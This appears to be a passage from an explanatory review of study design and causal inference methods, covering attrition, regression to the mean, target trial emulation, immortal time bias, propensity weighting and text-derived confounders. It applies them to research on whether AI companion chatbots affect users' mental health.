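Longer studies avoid the problem of a four-week horizon but lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters. Only 439 (37%) answered a second survey about a year later. Among them, people who used chatbots more intensively at follow-up reported lower well-being and less time with others in person.

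Attrition of this kind can produce a false association even if the heavy and light users were comparable at the start. Suppose there are 500 of each, and life improves over the year for 40% of each group. Half of the light users return for the second survey, whether or not their lives improved. Among the heavy users, half of those whose lives did not improve return, but only a quarter of those whose lives did, because the rest have lost interest in chatbots and in surveys about them. The researchers then see improvement in 40% of the returning light users but only 25% of the returning heavy users.

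Nobody knows whether something like this happened in the Character.AI study, but the people who returned for the second survey differed from those who didn't. The odds of returning were about 27% lower for each standard deviation increase in well-being in the first survey, and about 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in intensity of use. The second survey therefore over-represents people who were already doing less well and under-represents the heaviest users. The share of single people was also higher, at 52% compared with 41% in the first survey.

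Much of the loss came from people leaving Prolific, the website Zhang and colleagues used to recruit and pay participants. A year later, 59.54% of the original participants were no longer active there. The team could still contact roughly 478 people, and 439 of them, about 92%, answered. Refusals are therefore less of a concern than departures from Prolific, since people may have left because they had found a job, fallen ill or run out of time.

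The team tried to correct for attrition with a method named after the economist James Heckman, which estimates each person's probability of returning and then adds a term based on that probability to the model of well-being. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection to their well-being. The team used the number of tasks each person had previously completed on Prolific that researchers had approved. This number predicted returning very well, but people who do many paid surveys may also spend more time at home alone. If so, the number is connected to well-being in another way. Zhang and colleagues say that the correction can't remove bias from factors they did not observe.

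Even if no one had dropped out, it would still be unclear whether chatbot use lowered well-being or lower well-being led people to use chatbots. After adjustment for initial well-being and for chatbot use at follow-up, initial use had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. The negative association depends on use at follow-up, which people reported in the same survey as their well-being. The team's explanation is that chatbots displace human company, but it asked about time spent with other people only in the follow-up survey. People who lost touch with friends during the year and then turned to a chatbot would have given the same answers.

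### When users improve

Claims of benefit need the same scrutiny. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. The users answered a short questionnaire at the start and again after four weeks. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a scale from 0 to 10, and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02. Relationship satisfaction and the number of days people left home also rose. The gains were between 0.14 and 0.26 standard deviations. Answers to a question about having special abilities, included to detect inflated self-belief, showed no change.

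The study had no comparison group, and people tend to look for help when they feel unusually bad. Many would have felt better a month later without any help, because bad spells often pass. Statisticians call this regression to the mean: after an extreme measurement, the next one tends to be closer to the usual level. If two measurements have the same average and spread, and the correlation between them is r, then

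expected second score = usual average + r × (first score − usual average).

In the Ash study, starting scores explained 28.1% of the variation in life satisfaction at week four, a correlation of about 0.53. Suppose people like Ash's users normally average 6.0, and these users downloaded the app during a dip to 4.96. The formula then predicts a second score of 6.0 + 0.53 × (4.96 − 6.0) ≈ 5.45, almost exactly what the study found, even if the app did nothing. An average of 6.0 is plausible, since the cross-national figure that Van Swearingen and colleagues cite is 6.7. But if these users had been at about 5 for years, there would be no dip to recover from, and the gain would need another explanation. A group of similar people who had to wait a month for the app would show how much improvement to expect without it.

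The change of season could also have contributed. Participants signed up between January and June, so for those in the northern hemisphere the days were mostly getting longer and warmer, which might by itself lead people to leave home more often.

The sample also leaves out people who gave up on the app. Everyone in it had answered the questionnaire at week four, and people who found Ash useless or upsetting were less likely to have stayed long enough to answer it. The participants used Ash on a median of 19 days out of 28, compared with 11 in a random sample of other users. Even the comparison sample included only people who had opened the app in their fourth week, so the gap in use between the participants and everyone who tried Ash was probably larger.

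Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, including regression to the mean and the lack of a control group. Two of the four work for Slingshot AI, and the other two disclose payments or funding from it.

In this study the regular users look better off, unlike in the ChatGPT trial. Among people with the same starting score, each additional day of use was associated with life satisfaction 0.027 points higher at week four, so people who used the app on 19 days scored about 0.2 points higher than people who used it on 11. Ash may help people who use it regularly. Or people whose mood was already improving may have found it easier to keep up a routine, while those who were getting worse stopped opening the app. Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest encouraging users to return consistently, but this would improve users' lives only if the first explanation is correct.

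## How can usage data be made to imitate a randomised trial?

Many problems in studies of heavy and regular users come from researchers' choices about when to start following people and whom to keep in the analysis. Target trial emulation is a way to avoid such problems. Researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would like to run, called the target trial, and then imitate each part with the data they have. A dispute about hormones and heart disease shows how much this can change a result.

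### Hormones and the heart

In the 1990s millions of women took oestrogen and progestin after the menopause, and observational studies suggested that the hormones protected the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 meta-analysis in which women on the combined treatment had about a third less risk of coronary heart disease than other women (relative risk 0.66).

The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to the hormones or a placebo. In *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease*, Manson, Hsia and colleagues (2003) report a hazard ratio of 1.24 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.54), meaning that among women who had not yet developed the disease, the rate of new cases was 24% higher with hormones. In the first year it was 81% higher. The absolute difference over the whole trial was small, at 39 cases per 10,000 person-years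 with hormones against 33 with the placebo.

Confounding was an obvious possible explanation, since women who took hormones might have been healthier in other ways, but the design of the observational studies was also at fault. The Nurses' Health Study, one of the most influential, asked participants about hormones every two years. As Prentice explains in *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research*, a nurse who started taking them counted as a non-user until her next questionnaire, and permanently if she stopped before it. A heart attack soon after starting could therefore be recorded as a non-user's. Many of the "current users" had also taken hormones for years and had already come through the most dangerous period.

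*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalysed the nurses' data as a sequence of trials, each comparing women who had just started hormones with eligible women who had not. The hazard ratio was 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 for the whole follow-up, revealing an early harm in data that had seemed to show protection.

The results don't fully match the trial's. The interval around 1.42 runs from 0.92 to 2.20, so it is consistent with no effect, and 0.96 is still below the trial's 1.24. The team attributes the differences largely to time since menopause and length of follow-up. The team also knew the trial's result beforehand. Prentice praises the reanalysis but asks whether anyone would have found the early harm without the trial.

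A survey of a chatbot's current users could miss early harm in the same way. If the chatbot caused a crisis in 1% of new users within a month, and those users all then deleted it, a comparison of non-users with people who had used it for six months would include none of those crises.

### A protocol for one question

Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, divide a trial's protocol into seven parts and discuss time zero, the start of follow-up, separately. The table applies their scheme to an imaginary provider that lets new users choose between a default assistant and a companion, which has a name and a backstory and talks like a friend. The question is whether adults who start with the companion have more crisis contacts within 90 days. Crisis contacts are emergency department visits or unplanned hospital admissions for a mental health crisis.

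| Part | Target trial | Imitation with usage logs |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults opening their first account between January and June, with no use of a companion chatbot in the past year, who agree to share their health records | The same, using account data, a question at sign-up about other chatbots, and health records going back a year |
| Strategies | Talk to the companion at least once a week for 90 days, or talk to the default assistant at least once a week for 90 days without opening the companion | The same, since the logs record the persona and date of each conversation |
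| Assignment | Random, and participants know which persona they have | Group people by the persona in their first conversation, then adjust for differences that existed before it |
| Time zero | Randomisation | The first message |
| Follow-up | Until a crisis contact, death, loss of access to the person's health records, or day 90 | The same, including people who stop using the chatbot |
| Outcome | First crisis contact, confirmed by doctors who do not know the persona | First crisis contact in the health records |
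| Causal contrasts | The effect of being assigned the companion, and the effect of using it as instructed | The effect of starting with the companion, and the effect of using it every week |
| Analysis | Compare 90-day risks as a difference and a ratio. For the effect of weekly use, adjust for what leads people to stop or switch | The same, and also adjust for age, sex, psychiatric history, earlier crises, country, date of joining and reason for signing up |

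The two columns follow the TARGET statement, a 21-item reporting checklist that Cashin, Hansford and colleagues published in 2025 as *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*. The checklist sets the trial's specification beside its emulation so that readers can see where they differ. It was needed because such studies often left out necessary information, as *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* found in a review of 200 of them. Cashin and colleagues advise against the term "emulated trial" because it might lead readers to think that the participants were randomised. They also say that the checklist is not a tool for judging a study's quality; a study can report every item and still be badly confounded.

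The outcome row shows why the logs alone are insufficient. A provider could count crises by searching conversations for suicidal statements. But if people confide more in a companion than in an assistant, the companion's users would appear to have more crises even if both groups had the same number. Hernán and Robins describe a similar problem with hormones, where doctors who know that a woman takes them may look harder for breast cancer. Hospital records avoid most of this bias and also cover people who have stopped using the chatbot.

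Logs have the advantage of covering many people. If 5 in 1,000 users of the default assistant and 6 in 1,000 users of the companion had a crisis contact, researchers would need about 86,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few trials could recruit that many, but a large provider could find them among its new users if enough agreed to share their health records.

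#### New users and a similar alternative

The protocol includes only new users, so it counts harm from the first message. It also excludes no one based on what happens after they start, unlike the study of Ash, which left out anyone who quit before week four.

A different target trial can still include current users, who either stop using the companion or continue. This trial is more relevant than one about starting for someone who has talked to a companion for a year. Hernán and Robins also suggest using such a trial as a check. If both starting and stopping appeared to reduce crises, at least one of the comparisons would probably be unfair.

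The default assistant serves as an active comparator, which means that the comparison group uses a similar product instead of nothing. People who sign up for either persona have all decided to try a chatbot, so they probably resemble each other more than they resemble people who never sign up. For the same reason, Richards-Belle, Launders and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of major adverse cardiovascular events with aripiprazole*, compared 20,404 UK patients who had each started one of four antipsychotics. Patients who take no antipsychotic would probably differ from them in how severe their illness is.

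However, an active comparator can't show how use compares with no use. If both personas caused the same number of crises, the study would find no difference between them. Researchers would also still need to adjust for loneliness, because lonely people may prefer the companion.

### Users who reached 100 sessions

In a trial, eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up coincide at randomisation. Analysts of usage logs choose these moments afterwards and can easily separate them by mistake, which can bias the results. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies, over 75% of which had an avoidable bias of this kind.

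Suppose a chatbot has no effect on mental health and gains 10,000 new users. Half use it often enough to reach their 100th session at the end of month three, unless they stop before then. The other half will never reach 100 sessions. In each half, 50 people a month have a first crisis and stop using the chatbot. An analyst follows all the users for six months and compares those who reached 100 sessions with those who did not.

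| | People | Crises in months 1–3 | Crises in months 4–6 | Six-month risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached 100 sessions | 4,850 | 0 | 150 | 3.1% |
| Did not reach 100 sessions | 5,150 | 300 | 150 | 8.7% |

This comparison, in which the chatbot appears to prevent almost two-thirds of crises, is biased in the chatbot's favour. Nobody in the top row could have had a crisis in the first three months, because a crisis would have stopped them from reaching 100 sessions. The 150 frequent users who did have one in that time are counted in the bottom row instead. Epidemiologists call the three months "immortal time", a term from studies in which the outcome was death.

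*Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a flawed study that defines aspirin users as people who filled at least three prescriptions after follow-up began. An analyst shouldn't define heavy users by their average daily minutes over the period in which the study counts crises, because that also groups people by what they did during follow-up.

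These errors can be very large. Hansford and colleagues describe a study in which the odds of lung cancer were 77% lower in people who had taken statins for more than four years than in non-users (odds ratio 0.23). That study included immortal time and people who were already taking statins when it began. When other researchers compared people starting statins with people who did not start them, the hazard ratio for cancer was 1.02, or almost no difference.

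One remedy is to start follow-up at the end of month three and compare only people who have had no crisis by then. In the example, this gives the right answer, with 150 crises among 4,850 people in each group. But it would miss any harm in the first three months, just as studies of established hormone users missed the early heart attacks.

### Starting to use a chatbot and continuing

A trial's intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being assigned to a strategy, whether or not people follow it. The closest equivalent in usage logs is the effect of starting use, which can be small even if prolonged use is dangerous. Suppose that using the companion for 90 days causes 10 extra crisis contacts per 1,000 people, but only one in ten people who try it continue for that long, and the rest stop after a few harmless days. The effect of starting is then 1 extra contact per 1,000 people.

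The per-protocol effect is the effect if everyone followed their strategy for the whole period. Richards-Belle and colleagues estimated both effects on heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths over five years. People who started aripiprazole had a risk ratio of 0.88 (interval 0.67 to 1.17) compared with people who started risperidone. The estimated ratio if everyone had continued the drug they started was 0.58 (0.39 to 0.84). By five years, more than 40% of patients in each group were no longer following their original treatment, so the two estimates could easily differ.

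Researchers disagree about how far to trust per-protocol estimates. The hormone reanalysis called intention-to-treat estimates "inappropriate when studying the safety" of a treatment compared with no treatment, because they can hide harm when many people stop. Prentice considers this harsh, because only random assignment guarantees comparable groups. People who continue a treatment may differ from those who stop, and correcting for this requires good data on why they stop, which usage logs often lack. But if most people abandon a chatbot within days, finding no effect of starting to use it is weak evidence that it is safe. A safety study should therefore report both the effect of starting and the effect of continued use.

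#### Cloning, censoring and weighting

To estimate the per-protocol effect, researchers censor each person who departs from their strategy, meaning that they stop following that person from then on. They then give more weight to similar people who continue, so that these people also represent those who were censored.

Some strategies need an extra step because a user's behaviour on the first day fits more than one of them. In the 100-session example, every new user could still follow either "reach 100 sessions by the end of month three" or "stay below 100 sessions". Researchers can make two copies of each person's record, called clones, and assign one to each strategy. They censor a clone when the person's behaviour no longer fits its strategy.

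Each strategy in the example begins with 10,000 clones. The 300 people who have a crisis in the first three months are still compatible with both strategies at that point, so their crises count under both. At the end of month three, 9,700 people remain, half of whom have reached 100 sessions. The researchers censor the other half under the first strategy, and give each remaining clone a weight of 2. The 150 later crises then count as 300, and the six-month risk is

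(300 + 2 × 150) / 10,000 = 6%.

The same calculation gives 6% for the second strategy, so the false benefit has disappeared.

A weight of 2 works for everyone only because frequent and infrequent users have the same risk in this example. If lonely people used the chatbot more and had more crises, the weights would have to account for loneliness. Loneliness may also change during follow-up, partly because of the chatbot, and then affect later use. Ordinary regression generally can't adjust for a factor like this without bias, but suitable weights can if the researchers have measured it.

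Hansford and colleagues describe how cloning resolved a conflict between observational studies of colon cancer and a randomised trial. The studies had grouped patients by how long their chemotherapy turned out to last, an approach that gave shorter treatment a hazard ratio for death of 3.33. Cloning, censoring and weighting reduced it to 0.96, the same as in the trial. The exact match is partly luck, since the interval around the emulation's estimate ran from 0.43 to 2.14.

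### People who could start at many times

An established user of the default assistant could switch to the companion in any week, and so has many possible time zeros. Choosing only one would discard a lot of information, so researchers can instead emulate a new trial every week, comparing people who switch that week with people who could have switched but did not. Someone who waits five weeks and then switches would appear in five trials as a non-switcher and in the sixth as a switcher. The analysis must allow for the same person appearing several times, or its confidence intervals will usually be too narrow.

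Interpreting the combined result is the harder problem. Gervasoni, De Bus and colleagues (2026), in *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation*, point out that researchers usually pool the trials in a regression model, which determines how much each trial counts. They propose first choosing which average to estimate, and compare three options.

Suppose switching to the companion causes 11 extra crises per 1,000 lonely people and 1 extra per 1,000 others. In a trial that begins when people join, 10,000 people are eligible and 10% are lonely, so the average effect is 2 extra crises per 1,000. Six months later, only 2,000 of them are still eligible and 40% of those are lonely, so the average effect is 5 per 1,000.

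| How to average the two trials | Extra crises per 1,000 | Whom the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Give each trial equal weight | 3.5 | The average trial |
| Weight each trial by its number of eligible people | 2.5 | The average occasion on which someone could switch |
| Adjust both trials to the mix of people at joining | 2.0 | The people who originally joined |

All three answers are correct. A provider deciding whether to offer the companion to everyone at sign-up would want the third, while a provider considering advertising it to established users might prefer the second.

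Gervasoni and colleagues also warn against pooling odds ratios or hazard ratios. In an earlier review, 30 of 38 studies reported one of these measures. An odds ratio for a whole group can change with the mix of people in it, even if the odds ratio for each kind of person stays the same and there is no confounding. In their simulation, the estimated odds ratio rose from one trial to the next although the programmed effect was constant. Risk differences do not have this problem.

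Wiener, Latour and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing causal estimands from sequential nested versus single point target trials*, simulated 5,000 groups of 5,000 patients with a liver disease that could only get worse. When the drug worked equally well for everyone, repeated trials gave the same result as a single trial at the first visit. When the drug halved the risk in mild cases but reduced it by only a tenth in severe ones, the repeated trials made the drug look less effective because they included more patients with severe disease. Reweighting the results to match the patients at their first visit removed the discrepancy, but also most of the gain in precision, which is the main reason for repeating the trials.

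### A product that changes during the study

A chatbot may change during a study, whereas a drug's ingredients usually stay the same. By day 90, the chatbot may have a new underlying model, a longer memory and different safety rules under the same name. "Using the companion" is then a mixture of exposures, and the consistency condition requires researchers to specify which mixture they mean.

Researchers could define the strategy as using the companion in whatever form the provider supplies. This is realistic, since most users accept updates without choosing them, but the result depends on when people joined. Suppose the old model causes 6 extra crisis contacts per 1,000 people over 90 days, at a steady rate, and a harmless model replaces it on 1 April. People who joined on 1 January spend all 90 days with the old model and have 6 extra contacts per 1,000. Those who joined on 15 February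 spend half their time with it and have 3, and those who joined on 1 April have none. With equal numbers in each group, the average is 3. This average is accurate for the past but would mislead anyone deciding in April whether to withdraw the companion. They should therefore report results by date of joining as well as overall.

To study one version, researchers could end follow-up when its replacement arrives. If everyone receives the update on the same day, this creates little selection bias because users' health did not determine the date. The risk of bias is greater if people choose when to upgrade or if paying subscribers receive the new model first. A study of a model that was available for 40 days also can't provide direct evidence about 90 days of use.

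The two personas may also run on different models. If the companion uses an older one, comparing it with the default assistant mixes the effect of the persona with the effect of the model. Researchers could restrict the study to periods when both personas used the same model, or state that they are comparing whole products. Either way, they need a dated record of every change to the model, its standing instructions, its memory and its safety filters. Comparing people who joined in the same week also helps, because both groups then get the same updates at the same point in follow-up.

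#### Reusing a trial of an earlier version

A randomised trial may have tested a model that the provider has since replaced. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) use a trial of earlier models to derive limits on the effect of an updated one. They had in mind tools that help doctors make decisions, such as sepsis warning systems, but a simple chatbot feature can illustrate the method.

Suppose a chatbot calculates each user's risk of a crisis on a scale from 0 to 100. In a trial, users in one group see a helpline card if their score is above 70, and users in the other group never see the card. The provider is considering raising the threshold to 80. The trial already includes people with scores above 80 who saw the card and people with scores of 80 or below who did not, so it covers everything the new version of the chatbot would do.

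But users may respond differently to the new version's cards if they trust it more. Chen and Oberst assume that, for the same output, a more accurate model never leads to worse outcomes. They also assume that when the model does nothing, people behave as they would without it. Under these assumptions, if the new version is more accurate, the trial gives a lower limit on how well its users would do. A trial that includes at least two models of different accuracy can reveal violations of these assumptions, which is one reason Chen and Oberst recommend including several. For example, if people who received the same output did worse with the more accurate model, the first assumption would be false.

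Lowering the threshold to 60 is harder to evaluate because nobody with a score between 60 and 70 saw a card in the trial. The method therefore has to allow for anywhere from none to all of them having a crisis contact if shown one. If 2% of users have such scores, the upper and lower limits on the overall risk are at least 20 per 1,000 apart. That gap is far too wide to detect a difference of 1 per 1,000, like the one in the companion example.

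The method is even harder to apply to conversation, because two models seldom write the same reply. Researchers would have to sort replies into a few types, such as those that agree with a delusion and those that question it. The method assumes that a model affects people only through its outputs and its measured performance. With replies sorted into types, it must also assume that two replies of the same type, from equally accurate models, have the same effect on a given user. This assumption is reasonable when the output is a helpline card, but hard to believe for three months of conversation with an AI companion.

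## How can differences between users be adjusted for when they lie in the text?

Even when a study carefully defines who enters and when follow-up begins, people who choose an AI companion still differ from people who choose a default assistant. Researchers can easily adjust for those differences once they have measured the relevant traits, such as loneliness. Providers seldom have such measurements, and the best evidence that a user was already distressed is often what that user typed before follow-up began.

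### Weighting by the probability of exposure

In the earlier example of 10,000 users, the chatbot had no effect, but heavy users became depressed almost twice as often as light users because more of them were lonely. Researchers who know which users are lonely can use stratification, comparing heavy and light users separately among lonely users and among the rest. Lonely users have a 20% risk of depression and the others have a 5% risk, whether their use is heavy or light. Since 10% of the population is lonely, the average risk is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5% for both heavy and light use.

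Stratification becomes impractical when users differ in many ways. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics produce more than a million possible groups, most of them empty. The propensity score, e(x), replaces these characteristics with one number, the probability that a person with characteristics x has the exposure. Analysts usually estimate it with a regression. In the example, where the exposure is heavy use, e(x) is 0.6 for lonely users and 0.1 for everyone else.

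Inverse probability weighting counts each exposed person 1/e(x) times and each unexposed person 1/(1 − e(x)) times, where e(x) is the probability of exposure for someone with measured characteristics x. If one in ten users who aren't lonely uses the chatbot heavily, each of those heavy users is counted ten times. According to *Statistical Methods to Adjust for Treatment Switching in Real‐World Clinical Studies*, this weighting creates a "pseudo-population" in which exposure no longer depends on the measured characteristics.

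| | Users | Weight | Weighted users | Weighted cases of depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, lonely | 600 | 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Heavy, not lonely | 900 | 1/0.1 = 10 | 9,000 | 450 |
| Light, lonely | 400 | 1/0.4 = 2.5 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Light, not lonely | 8,100 | 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 | 9,000 | 450 |

Heavy and light users now each represent 10,000 people with 650 cases, a risk of 6.5%.

Very large weights are a warning sign. If only one in 500 users of some kind chose the companion, each of them would count as 500 people, and a single crisis could dominate the result. Analysts can drop such users, but the estimate then describes a narrower population. They should also check that weighting has made the groups similar, usually with the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*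 (2026), weighting reduced the average gap across 843 characteristics from 0.18 to 0.06, but 12 characteristics still had gaps above 0.2.

Weighting fails if the propensity scores are wrong. Analysts can instead model the outcome, predicting everyone's risk with and without the exposure, but this fails if the predictions are wrong. Doubly robust estimation starts from the predictions and adds the weighted average of their errors. For example, an outcome model that ignores loneliness might predict an 11% risk under heavy use for everybody. The prediction is 9 points too low for lonely people and 6 points too high for the others, so the weighted average correction is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.5 points. This brings the estimate down to 6.5%, which is correct. If instead the predictions are right and the propensity scores are wrong, the errors average zero in every group, so the wrong weights don't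 bias the estimate. *Covariate Balancing Value Estimation for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) points out that this protection is lost when both models are wrong. Both will be wrong here if nobody measured loneliness.

### When mood and use affect each other

How much someone uses a chatbot can change over time. For example, a month of heavy use may lower their mood, which may then lead them to use it more. Suppose 8,000 people start using a chatbot and half of them, effectively at random, use it heavily in the first month. Afterwards, 50% of the heavy users are in low mood, compared with 25% of the light users. In the second month, 75% of the people in low mood use the chatbot heavily, compared with 25% of the rest. Later, 30% of those who were in low mood after the first month become depressed, compared with 10% of the others, regardless of how much they used the chatbot in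 the second month.

If everyone used the chatbot heavily in both months, half would experience low mood and 20% would become depressed. If everyone used it lightly, 15% would become depressed. The true effect is therefore 5 percentage points, but the standard analyses do not estimate it correctly.

| Analysis | Heavy in both months | Light in both months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
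| No adjustment | 25% | 12% | 13 points |
| Adjusting for mood | 30% if in low mood, 10% if not | 30% if in low mood, 10% if not | 0 points |
| Weighting | 20% | 15% | 5 points |

The unadjusted comparison exaggerates the harm because people in a low mood were more likely to keep using the chatbot heavily. Ordinary regression avoids this by comparing people in the same mood, but this removes the harm from the comparison because the chatbot caused it by lowering mood. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* describes the same "double bind" with antidepressants, where depression severity affects whether a woman takes them later in pregnancy, and earlier use affects severity.

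Adjusting for mood can also make heavy use look protective, much as adjusting for time spent made the engaging voice look protective in the earlier example. This can happen because light users whose mood fell anyway probably had some other trouble, such as a lost job.

A marginal structural model avoids both problems. It describes the average potential outcome under each pattern of use, without including mood:

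E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = α + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂,

where a₁ and a₂ equal 1 for heavy use in the first and second month and 0 for light use. In the example, α is 15%, β₁ is 5 points and β₂ is zero. Analysts usually estimate these numbers by weighting each person by the inverse probability of their whole history of use, given their mood at each step. Someone who used the chatbot heavily in both months gets a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 2.7 if they were in low mood in between, and 1/(0.5 × 0.25) = 8 if they weren't. There are 1,500 of the first kind and 500 of the second, so each kind represents 4,000 people and their combined risk is 20%. Mood affects the weights but is not held fixed in the comparison, so the harm that runs through it remains.

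A marginal structural model defines the effect, and weighting is one way to estimate it. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020) warn against treating the two as the same thing in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*. Weighting can become unstable with many time points. For example, a person with an even chance of heavy use in each of 13 weeks would have a weight of 2¹³ = 8,192. Analysts therefore usually multiply each week's weight by the probability of that week's use given earlier use alone, which keeps most weights closer to 1.

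How much this matters for chatbots depends on how strongly mood drives use. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms*, which followed adolescents for several years, found that depressive symptoms increased later social media use only very slightly and inconsistently. The effect could be stronger for a companion chatbot that people open when they feel low. Researchers need to measure mood repeatedly to find out, but usage logs contain little evidence of it beyond what users write.

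### Turning earlier text into measurements

Researchers can use text to adjust for confounders that nobody recorded, but only if they can measure those confounders from it. The review *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) calls this the major assumption of such work. Researchers also need text to work with, but the protocol in the previous section enrolled people at their first message, so the provider has no earlier conversations with them. The provider could instead study established users of the default assistant who later switch to the companion, since they may have left months of text. It could also use a new user's opening message, which the user types before receiving any reply.

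Public posts are a third possibility. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a year of Reddit posts from before and after people first posted in forums about Replika, a companion chatbot. The researchers estimated propensity scores from the earlier posts, using how often each person posted, the 500 most common words, counts of words with psychological meanings, and classifiers for signs of depression, loneliness and similar states. They then compared Replika users with other Reddit users who had similar scores. Matching reduced the largest standardised difference between the groups from 0.42 to 0.23, just below their limit of 0.25. But only 1,984 of the 3,451 Replika users they had identified remained in the matched analysis. If the rest were unusually lonely or attached, the study provides little evidence about the people who most concern regulators.

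Researchers can also summarise text with a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates how much of each user's text belongs to each topic, such as 12% sleep and 30% work. Another option is to use a language model to convert the text into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. An embedding retains more context than a topic model, but it is hard to tell which of the numbers represents despair. A more transparent method is to have a language model answer specific questions about each user's text, such as whether the user mentioned insomnia before 1 March, and quote the passage that supports each answer. A clinician can check the answers, but this method captures only what the researchers thought to ask about.

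Whatever the method, researchers shouldn't choose the text measures by looking at how they change the estimated effect. With thousands of possible measures, some will produce an impressive result by chance. *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) cites earlier work recommending that researchers either commit to an analysis in advance or split the sample, developing the measures on one part and estimating the effect on the other.

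### Text written after exposure

Suppose a user starts with the companion on 1 March and writes on 20 March, "I hadn't slept for weeks before I met you." The sentence describes February, before the exposure began, but the exposure affects whether the user writes it. A companion that asks about feelings will draw out more such confessions than an assistant that answers questions about spreadsheets, so two equally sleepless users would look different in the text.

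*Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference* (2022) uses the term "treatment leakage" for text that carries information about the exposure as well as the confounder. When the exposure has influenced the text, adjusting for the text partly adjusts for a consequence of the exposure, but ignoring it leaves some confounding in place.

Fujita and Hattori's *Information Set Emulation* (2026) proposes a way to separate usable from unusable evidence in medical records, and they write that it extends to the logs of digital platforms. Each feature that an AI system extracts gets a "causal certificate". The certificate contains the source passage, the version of the extraction model, and the feature's proposed role, such as prior state, consequence of treatment or sign of the outcome. It also states when the fact was true, when it was measured, when it was recorded, and when it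 became available to whoever chose the treatment. If a feature might be a consequence of treatment, analysts leave it out of the main estimate and report how much the answer could change under each remaining interpretation.

The times matter because the numbers alone can't show whether a feature came before treatment or was caused by it. In one of Fujita and Hattori's examples, the same table of treatments, features and outcomes implies an effect of 25 percentage points if the feature came before treatment and 46 points if treatment caused it. One check is to run the extraction twice, the second time with everything about the period after treatment masked. If the extracted "prior" state changes, the first extraction used information from after treatment.

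Fujita and Hattori tested the idea on simulated patients with a true treatment effect of 0.64. Adjusting only for the record's structured fields gave an estimate of 1.39, because those fields omitted the doctor's judgement of how ill the patient was. Adding every AI-extracted feature, including those from later notes, gave 0.14. Using only certified features gave 0.66. The simulation was deliberately favourable, with accurate extraction and correct certificates. Moderate extraction errors made the estimate too high by 0.27, and mixing a modest amount of later information into the certified feature made it too low by 0.31. The paper uses no real patient data, so it doesn't show how often an AI system would assign the right certificates.

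Studies of chatbots can easily misdate when a person started using one. Yuan and colleagues dated exposure from a person's first post in a Replika forum, but they selected people who had written phrases such as "my Replika", and some of these people had probably been using the app before they first posted. Some of the posts that the team treated as written before exposure may therefore already reflect use of the app.

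### Text that gives the exposure away

Text written before any reply can cause a different problem. If the companion is called Luna, many opening messages will begin "Hi Luna", and a model that estimates propensity scores from these messages will identify the companion's users almost perfectly. The analyst will then have created a failure of positivity, because the users' scores will be close to 1 and everybody else's close to 0, leaving no comparable people in the two groups.

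*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) proves a limit on how many comparable people can remain. If the best possible classifier would guess a person's exposure wrongly with probability R, at most a share R/a of people have propensity scores between a and 1 − a. For example, if the best classifier can identify the persona from the opening message 99% of the time, R is 0.01, and at most 0.01/0.1 = 10% of users can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

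Neubrander and colleagues propose masking the words that define the exposure. They simulated documents in which certain words signalled the exposure and other topics acted as confounders. When a topic model included the signalling words, 99.98% of documents had propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. Deleting those words reduced the share to 1.7%, and the bias of the weighted estimate fell from 0.090 to 0.009, against a true effect of 0.5. They also tried a method that removes all linear information about the exposure from the topic shares. It restored the overlap between exposed and unexposed documents but left a bias of 0.110, the same as with no adjustment, because it removed the confounders too.

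An analyst of companion use should therefore mask "Luna" but keep "I have nobody to talk to". Both predict the choice of persona, but only the loneliness expressed in the second also affects the risk of depression. The distinction is harder to make when the exposure is a style of reply, which is closer to the paper's setting. Nobody can list all the words that make a reply flattering, and some of them may also reflect the topic of the conversation.

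### Distress that nobody typed

Many unhappy people use a chatbot only for homework or code. Suppose only half of the lonely people in the 10,000-user example ever mention being lonely, and this share is the same for heavy and light users. Adjusting for stated loneliness gives a depression risk of 9.3% under heavy use and 6.1% under light use. The risk ratio falls from 1.93 to 1.53, still far from the true value of 1. A better language model would not help, because the missing information isn't in the text.

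A short questionnaire at sign-up would help more, if most users answered it. Without one, researchers can at least calculate how strong an unmeasured difference would have to be to explain their result.

### When a model labels the data

Researchers often need a language model to label the exposure or the outcome as well, since nobody can read millions of conversations. False positives can greatly inflate a count of rare cases. In a comparison between groups, the bias depends mainly on whether the error rates are the same in both.

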